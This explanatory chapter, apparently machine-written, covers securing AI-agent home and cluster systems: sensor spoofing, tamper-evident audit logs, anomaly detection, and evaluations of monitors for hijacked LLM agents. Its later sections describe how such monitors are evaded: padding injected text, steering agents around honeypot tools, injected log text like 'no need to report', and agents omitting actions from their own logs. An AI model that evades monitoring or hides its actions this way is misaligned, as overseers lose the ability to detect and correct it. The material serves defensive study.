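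The guarantee requires some secure sensors and noise within known limits. The method caps the extra movements, and the designer can estimate a suitable cap before the machine sets off. Tian and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone whose satellite navigation and LiDAR were under attack. A simulation can confirm that the mathematics works, but it can't show how often wind or a worn motor would cause false alarms on a real drone.

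### When two sensors are really one

The guarantees of all these methods depend on how many sensors are false, and therefore on how hard it is to falsify several at once. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) concludes that combining sensors makes simple attacks harder. But it also describes an experiment in which attackers took control of a system's estimate of a device's tilt by using sound and magnetic fields on all three of its sensors in a particular order.

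Tharayil and colleagues found that a magnetic field at about 27 kilohertz disturbed the gyroscope in a Galaxy S5, probably by making a metal cover over the chips vibrate. They had assumed that magnetic fields would not affect the gyroscope. The effect was weaker than that of sound, and they could not use it to choose the gyroscope's readings. They note that an attacker who learned to control both sensors with a magnetic field could in theory defeat the comparison between them.

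At the front door, one simple act may be enough to fool two sensors.

| Two sources of evidence | One act that falsifies both |
|---|---|
| The phone's Bluetooth signal and its satellite position | Stealing the phone |
| The phone and the door button | Bringing the stolen phone to the door and pressing the button |
| Two cameras with the same face-recognition software | Wearing a realistic mask |
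| A phone and a camera that report through one hub | Taking over the hub |
| The phone and a code that only the resident knows | Threatening the resident |

The owner should pair sensors whose shared weakness is least likely to matter. A phone and a camera on separate connections are better than two cameras, even if each camera is more accurate than the phone.

The comparator must also be able to detect when its sensors disagree. The autonomous vehicle that Hallyburton and Pajic attacked had working cameras but still hit a barrel that the corrupted LiDAR data had hidden. Many systems combine sensors to get the best estimate in normal conditions, which is different from checking whether one sensor's readings are false. Li and colleagues list the fragility of such combined perception among overlooked safety problems in robots and similar systems.

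### What to do when sensors disagree

Keeping a door locked is usually the right response when sensors disagree. If the resident's phone places her on the doorstep but the camera shows no one there, this delays her by a few minutes at worst on most days. It could do her serious harm on a freezing night or if she needs medicine from the house.

The same rule would be dangerous on the inside of the door, because people have to be able to leave during a fire, when smoke may block the cameras' view and the power may fail. The inside handle should therefore open the door mechanically, whatever the guard decides.

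An attacker can also cause disagreement on purpose, by covering a camera or jamming a phone. If the comparator falls back on the phone alone, a burglar who can relay the phone's signal can get in by taping over the lens. The fallback should be at least as hard to abuse as the normal route. It could require either a second person's approval as well as the phone, or the metal key kept at the neighbour's house. The request for approval should also include a warning that the sensors disagree.

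Some machines can't safely refuse or stop. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, that physical actions are typically irreversible. They argue that such systems must be able to detect, isolate and compensate for faults while running, with safeguards suited to the particular machine.

| Machine | Reasonable first response | Remaining danger |
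|---|---|---|
| Front door, from outside | Stay locked and offer a stronger fallback | An attacker can delay the resident |
| Front door, from inside | Open by hand | An intruder who is already inside can let others in |
| Slow indoor robot | Stop | It may block a corridor or an exit |
| Car on a motorway | Slow down and leave the traffic, using the sensors that still agree | A sudden stop could cause a crash |
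| Drone in flight | Continue on the remaining sensors and land | The height reading may be the false one |

To continue on the remaining sensors, the phone has to identify which one to drop. Comparing the gyroscope with the magnetometer shows only that they disagree, not which one is wrong. Tharayil and colleagues suggest adding a second detector that looks for unnatural patterns in each sensor separately. This can identify a sensor that an attacker has filled with noise, but not one that is replaying plausible readings. Once the false sensor is identified, the phone can estimate the missing values from the others, with less precision. If it can't be identified, Tharayil and colleagues recommend reporting an error to the app that requested the reading, but they leave open how the app should handle it.

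Dropping a sensor automatically is risky when the attacker controls the majority. In the garden, the two false sensors outvoted the gate camera. If the comparator had then marked the camera as broken and ignored its readings, a burglary the next night would have been even easier. The comparator should keep recording the outvoted sensor's readings and alert the owner, who can look at the path or phone the resident.

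The owner can test all this before an attack. Feng and colleagues propose measuring recovery by deliberately introducing faults and recording how often the fallback works and how long it takes. At home, that means covering the camera, switching off the hub or leaving the phone in the car, then checking that the door still keeps strangers out and lets the resident in and out.

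## Audit logs and the detection of misuse

Tests like these won't cover every attack. A forgery that satisfies both the comparator and the guard opens the door without raising an alarm. The owner then has to discover it from the audit log, the ordered record of requests, decisions, evidence and outcomes. For this to work, the attacker must be unable to rewrite the log, and someone has to find the few bad entries among many good ones. METR's staff, for example, overlooked three weeks of stolen usage.

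### What an entry holds

A log entry such as "03:04, front door unlocked" doesn't show on whose authority the agent unlocked the door. To trace a forged grant or a false sensor reading, the owner needs to know the inputs to the decision as well as the resulting action.

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The manager agent | Identifies the agent that asked |
| Lease | Number 311, written by the root agent at 03:03 | Identifies the grant that allowed the action |
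| Readings | Phone, 5 seconds old, with the verifier's signature | Shows which sensor to doubt |
| Policy and state versions | Policy p12, state c41 | Lets the owner repeat the decision |
| Decision | Allowed, or refused with the conditions that failed | Shows whether the guard followed its policy |
| Outcome | The bolt opened at 03:04:12 | Shows whether the action took place |

The sender field is useful only if each agent has its own identity. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate principals.

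It also matters when the system writes the log entry. If it does so after the action, a crash in between leaves an open door and no record, and an attacker may be able to cause that crash. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a permission checker for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex that saves the decision to disk before it returns permission, and refuses the action if it can't save the entry. Twenty simultaneous requests produced one log with all 20 entries. Checking the policy and saving the record added a median of about 85 milliseconds to each call, a delay too short to notice at a front door.

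An entry written before an action can't contain its result, so the system needs a second entry afterwards. In one of Zhou's tests, Codex edited a file with permission but never reported that it had finished, and the log contained only the decision to allow the edit. For the front door, the second entry should record the position of the bolt itself, as reported by the lock.

Entries can also lose details that matter. The part of CATP that translates Codex's requests joined a command's arguments with spaces before recording them, so a command that prints "a b" and another that prints "ab" had identical records. A home system would have the same fault if it recorded "unlock door" for both the front door and the garage, and cryptography applied afterwards could not recover the difference.

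### A chain of three entries

To make changes visible, the recorder can link the entries with a hash function, which computes a digest of whatever data it receives. Each entry's hash covers the previous entry's hash as well as its own contents. Chepuri and Srivastava use this method for their robot's log:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ m ‖ i ‖ aᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ dᵢ ‖ eᵢ)

Here ‖ joins the fields, m is the mission's identifier, i is the entry's number, a is the action, s is the state, t is the time and d is the decision. The last field, e, is a digest of the evidence, which includes the policy version and the reason for the decision. The fields need clear boundaries, because otherwise "1" followed by "23" would give the same hash as "12" followed by "3".

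Suppose the front-door log has three entries. In E₁, the resident comes home at 18:42. In E₂, a burglar who controls the root agent unlocks the door at 03:04. In E₃, the guard refuses his request to open the garage at 03:20. Starting from a fixed public value L₀, the recorder computes

L₁ = H(L₀ ‖ E₁)

L₂ = H(L₁ ‖ E₂)

L₃ = H(L₂ ‖ E₃)

If the burglar changes the time in E₂, the contents no longer match L₂. But a hash function has no secret key, so he can recompute the hashes to match. The owner can detect this if she has stored an anchor, a copy of the latest hash and its number, somewhere he can't alter. The table shows which changes she would notice by checking the log alone, and which by comparing it with an anchor of L₂ or L₃.

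| Change to the log | Log alone | Anchor of L₂ | Anchor of L₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit E₂ and leave the hashes as they were | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Delete E₂ and leave the other hashes as they were | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Delete E₂, renumber E₃ and recompute its hash | Missed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Delete E₃ | Missed | Missed | Noticed |
| Delete E₂ and E₃ | Missed | Noticed | Noticed |
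| Replace the whole log with a new chain | Missed | Noticed | Noticed |

Signing each hash would stop the burglar from recomputing it, unless he also had the recorder's key. It wouldn't stop him from deleting entries at the end, because the remaining entries would still be genuine and correctly signed.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an anchor protects the entries it covers. An attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of changing, inserting, deleting or reordering those entries without changing the final hash. The proof starts at the first altered entry, where the original and altered chains put different data into the hash function. If both chains still end with the same hash, then at the first point from that entry onward where their hashes match, two different inputs have produced the same output. A good hash function makes this practically impossible to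 achieve.

The theorem does not cover entries added after the last anchor. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries with an anchor at entry 400. Cutting the log to 350 entries left a valid chain, but an auditor with the anchor could tell that entries were missing. When the log was cut to 550 entries, an auditor could not detect the loss even with the anchor.

The owner can shorten this gap by anchoring more often. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings, which is easy for a door that opens a few times a day. CATP's anchor takes under 200 bytes however long the log is. But Zhou points out that a schedule guarantees nothing if publication fails, and CATP leaves publication to whoever deploys it. A burglar could cut the internet connection before acting, so a missing anchor should raise an alert.

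The anchor also has to be outside the attacker's reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the same operator as the agents still requires trust in that operator, and proposes storing anchors on a blockchain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system that runs on a different machine from the agent, suggests a public transparency log or cloud storage that blocks deletion. A household could simply send each hash to the partner's phone.

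A permanent log of the front door keeps a lasting record of when the resident comes and goes, so *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents and clears them after a set period. Each entry's hash covers a digest of the contents, so the chain still verifies after the contents are cleared.

### A recorder that cannot act

The recorder should be separate from the root agent and have no authority over devices, as in HearthNet. An attacker who takes over the recorder can still write false entries.

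Even a perfect hash chain protects only the entries added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If a compromised agent opens the door without reporting it, the log will contain no record of the action.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an auditor who has only an agent's log can't tell whether every action was authorised, however good the log's signatures are. An agent that performs two authorised actions can produce the same log as one that performs those two and an unauthorised third, which it leaves out. Zhao also reports an experiment in which researchers tampered with what the software running an agent recorded about itself. The software's own hash-chained log revealed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software revealed all of them.

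The owner needs a second record that the agents don't write. The lock could count how often its bolt opens and report the total directly to the recorder. If the lock counts seven openings since Monday and the log has six permitted unlocks, someone may have bypassed the guard, an entry may have gone missing, or the neighbour may have used the metal key. The owner can't tell which from the difference alone, but she knows where to look. If the log has seven unlocks and the lock counts six, she should check whether the bolt jammed or the log contains an invented entry.

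If the record of leases is complete, a single opening without a matching lease disproves the claim that every opening had one. To support the claim, the owner needs an independent record of every opening and a matching lease for each. Zhao recommends that an auditor answer "undecidable" when a necessary record is missing. This is better than treating the gap as proof of innocence or guilt.

### Four ways to look for misuse

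Anomaly detection flags recorded activity that departs from an expected pattern. This pattern can come from a rule, a principal's own history, the usual order of events, or the links between events.

The simplest way to detect misuse in an audit log is with explicit rules. The owner might ask for an alert about any unlock between midnight and 5 a.m., or about two presence readings that imply a person moved impossibly fast. Rules are easy to understand and test, but each one catches only what its author thought of.

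A program can instead learn each principal's usual behaviour. It can give an event with probability p the score −log₂ p, so that rarer events score higher. If one in eight of the root agent's unlock leases falls between six and seven in the evening, a lease at that time scores 3. If one in 500 falls between three and four in the morning, a lease then scores about 9. The owner sets the score that triggers an alert. This method needs no list of attacks, but it will also flag harmless changes in routine, such as the resident's first week of night shifts. If an attacker is already active while the program is learning, it will treat the attacker's behaviour as normal.

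The order of actions can reveal misuse even when each action looks ordinary. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and flags runs that break it or whose steps don't make sense together. At the front door, the resident's message normally comes first, followed by a manager's proposal, a lease and an unlock command. If a thief writes a lease with a stolen credential, the lease and unlock command appear without the message and proposal that normally precede them. The order doesn't reveal a thief who has taken over the resident's chat account, because all four steps still occur in the usual sequence.

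A graph shows how events depend on one another. Each grant, reading and action is a node, and an arrow from a reading to a lease means that the lease relied on that reading. *SentinelAgent* (2025) looks for anomalies in single nodes, in the connections between agents and in longer paths. *OCR-APT* (2025), which searches the logs of ordinary computers for intruders, flags small groups of connected events. These groups give an investigator more context than a single odd event and a clearer starting point than an alert about the whole graph.

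Two cases show how the methods differ. In the first, the root agent issues a valid lease at three in the morning while the resident's phone is in the house. In the second, the log records her phone at the front door at 18:42 and her watch at her office, 10 kilometres away, at 18:43.

| Method | Valid lease at 3 a.m. | Phone and watch in distant places |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Flags it if the owner wrote a rule about night-time unlocks | Flags it if a rule compares the two devices |
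| Usual behaviour | Flags it as rare for this principal | May miss it, because she is often in both places |
| Order of events | Flags it if no message from the resident came first | Flags an arrival home without a departure from the office |
| Graph | Traces the lease back to the account or credential behind it | Shows which unlocks relied on the disputed reading |

An alert in either case gives the owner a reason to ask what happened, but it doesn't prove an attack. The resident may have let in a friend who missed the last train, or left her watch on her desk.

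### Results from agent logs

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested several detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Some were trained on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial agent runs in areas such as email, banking and medicine. A statistical model that used tool counts and general features of each run, such as its length, caught 77.1% of the attacks in AgentDrift's test set but also flagged 19.2% of the harmless runs.

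These detectors, trained on AgentDrift, failed when the researchers tested them on the AgentDojo benchmark. Given one hijacked run and one normal run, they ranked the hijacked one as more suspicious 47–52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. One detector, which read the full text, had been almost perfect on AgentDrift because the generator had left clues. For instance, "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs but only 5% of the attacked ones. A detector trained on another company's agents may fail in the same way on the buyer's own.

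AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, performed better. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of the normal ones. With a smaller open model, Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the normal ones. Abbasi and colleagues note that the monitor's developer, Meta, had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the result. In all these tests, the detectors examined finished sessions, so they could not have raised an alert before the attack ended.

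*AgentShield* (2026) places fake tools among an agent's real ones as traps, so that a hijacked agent may reveal itself by using one. On AgentDojo tasks, it caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and all 125 that succeeded against GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs with GPT-4o-mini. An agent doing legitimate work has little reason to use a fake tool, but an attacker who learns which tools are fake can tell the agent to avoid them.

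It is uncertain how well any of these rates would hold up against such an attacker. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of agent detectors, including those of TraceAegis and SentinelAgent, and found that only one tested attackers who adapted to the detector. Their own tests did not include adaptive attackers either, but they did try a simple manipulation, adding 1,200 characters to the text that an attacker had planted. The detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the statistical model and from 68.2% to zero for a model that read the sequence of tool calls. They didn't check whether the longer text would still have misled an agent.

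### Behavioural attestation on computing clusters

Behavioural attestation checks what an agent does while it runs, whereas attestation of a phone's start-up software shows what the phone loaded. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on scientific computing clusters, where many users share storage and machines. A hijacked agent there has its user's valid credentials and can send stolen data out inside its normal encrypted traffic to a language model.

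Before an agent starts a task, AEGIS sets limits based on that task. They cover the files the agent may read, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, the time and memory it may use, and the data it may share with other agents. A program on each machine monitors the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed summary every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the limits. The verifier also compares activity across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards without permission to share.

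The team staged four kinds of attack:

- instructions hidden in shared data files
- instructions left in temporary storage by another user's job
- a compromised tool
- two agents that cooperate to move stolen data

AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because the team started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to 50 milliseconds but increased the verifier's share of processor time from 0.04% to 0.44%.

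Comparing AEGIS with simpler methods is more informative. Watching network traffic, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks. A program that judged each agent separately by its behaviour caught none. AEGIS missed exactly one attack each time the team switched off one of its special checks. With only limits on file paths, it caught none.

The evidence is still thin. The same team wrote the attacks and the limits, and it reports no test in which attackers knew the limits and worked around them. The system raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six simulated workflows, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the limits do not cover does not count as a violation. A household could give its root agent a similar profile, with a rule that every unlock lease must follow a message from the resident.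 That rule would catch the thief with the stolen credential but not the thief with access to the resident's chat account.

### The base-rate problem

The security researcher Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 1999 that an accurate intrusion detector can still produce mostly false alerts, because intrusions are so rare. Let π be the share of events that are malicious, D the share of those that the detector catches, and F the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are true is

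πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a company's agents produce a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding an attack. The table shows the results for lower false-alarm rates.

| Harmless events flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
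|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

For half the alerts to be true, the detector can flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely helps, since it adds one true alert every ten days.

Published detectors are far from this standard. AlignmentCheck's 3.8% false-alarm rate would produce 38,000 false alerts in a million harmless sessions. Even if one session in 50 were an attack, only about a third of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be correct. The problem is hard to see in most evaluations because their test data contain so many attacks. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the data.

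A detector that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise them in use. If it raises none in n independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. AgentShield's 485 runs without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, and AEGIS's 42 actions without one are compatible with a rate of about 7%. To show that a detector flags fewer than one in 100,000 harmless events, its developers would need about 300,000 harmless events without an alert.

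A second check on each alert can reduce false alarms. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, passes suspicious logs to a language-model agent that classifies them. This cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% and caught only slightly fewer real anomalies. In the company's case, a 60% cut would leave 400 false alerts a day, or 40 for each true one. Two checks that made independent mistakes could do much better, since false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1% would combine to 0.001%. In practice, the same features of a harmless event may trigger both checks.

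Counting incidents instead of events also helps. If all ten malicious events belong to one break-in, the company can miss nine of them and still detect it. A graph can be used to group related alerts, which gives the analyst fewer cases to read, with more information in each.

A single household can handle false alerts more easily than the company can. If its door opens four times a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of openings, the owner will get one or two false alerts a year, and she can check each in a few seconds by remembering whether she came home. A security firm using the same detector on a million such doors would get 4,000 false alerts a day, and its staff would not know when each resident came home.

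### Intruders who look normal

Intruders who behave like normal users are harder to detect. If a thief uses the resident's account to open the door at 18:40 on a Tuesday, when she usually comes home, almost nothing in the log distinguishes him from her. Lowering the detector's alert threshold far enough to catch him would also flag the resident most evenings.

Harmless behaviour that looks suspicious causes false alerts. AgentDrift includes harmless runs designed to resemble attacks. The statistical model tested by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. If one run in 50 is an attack, about 12% of the model's alerts are true when all the harmless runs are ordinary, but only 4% when they all resemble attacks. A household with shift workers, teenagers and frequent guests should expect a higher rate of false alerts than any detector's published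 figure.

A separate problem is that a language model reading the log may follow instructions an attacker has written into it. The log may contain messages, web pages and the plain-language reason for a lease. An attacker may have written any of these, and the hash chain preserves the text unchanged. A person would read the entry "Scheduled test, no need to report" as evidence, but a model may treat it as an instruction.

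The owner can limit the damage by running explicit rules on structured fields, such as the time, sender and lease number, and by allowing a model to add alerts but not dismiss any. AlignmentCheck offers partial protection because it omits tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive. However, it still reads the agent's tool arguments, where a hijacked agent can put an attacker's words.

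### Responding to an alert

The right response to an alert depends on how likely the alert is to be true and how much harm the response would do. Suspending an agent is worthwhile when pL > C, where p is the probability of an attack, L is the further loss that suspension would prevent, and C is the harm done by suspending an innocent agent. If p is 1%, L must be more than 100 times C. Pausing unlock leases for five minutes may meet this condition, but stopping every agent in a hospital probably would not.

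AEGIS grades its responses by the severity of the violation. For a minor violation it slows the agent down, and for a moderate one it withdraws access to shared files. For a severe violation it suspends the job, and for a critical one it ends the job and revokes its credentials. Grading the responses reduces what an attacker can gain by deliberately setting off alarms to get an honest agent shut out.

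After a suspicious unlock at the front door, the owner could proceed as follows:

1. Suspend new unlock leases, but leave the inside handle and the metal key working.
2. Copy the log to another device and compare it with the last anchor, before anyone resets the root agent and destroys evidence.
3. Revoke the credential that the attacker may hold, then void the leases issued under it.
4. Re-verify the evidence. She can ask the other members of the household where they were, compare the lock's count with the log, and take new readings from sensors that the attack did not involve.
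5. Follow the graph from the suspect lease or reading to everything that relied on it, and undo what she can.
6. Restore the root agent's authority only after finding out how the attacker got in.

An action is easiest to undo when it changed only a record. The owner can restore an earlier policy, cancel a standing instruction or remove a key that the attacker added. *BRA-Audit* (2026) places checks at selected points in the work of a group of agents and treats each point that passes as a trusted position. If a later check fails, the system can block the work, clean it, isolate it or return to an earlier state. But it can't take back an email that an agent has sent, and relocking a door doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

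Even fast detection can come too late to prevent harm. A lock takes an estimated 500 milliseconds to turn, so a detector as fast as AEGIS in its normal setting would raise the alarm as the bolt finished moving. In the cluster tests, between 50 and 519 bytes left the system before detection. That is very little of a database, but more than enough to hold a 256-bit (32-byte) secret key.

The total delay also includes the time until someone acts. If the system raises an alert at 03:04 and the resident reads it at breakfast, the delay is about four hours, however fast the detector was. For serious alerts, the system should suspend leases automatically, then wake her.

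Detection is most valuable when harm builds up through repetition. METR's attacker used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, an average of nearly $30,000 a day, so an alert on the second day could have prevented most of the loss. If a single unlock lets a burglar in to take the jewellery, an alert afterwards can only help the owner stop him from coming back.
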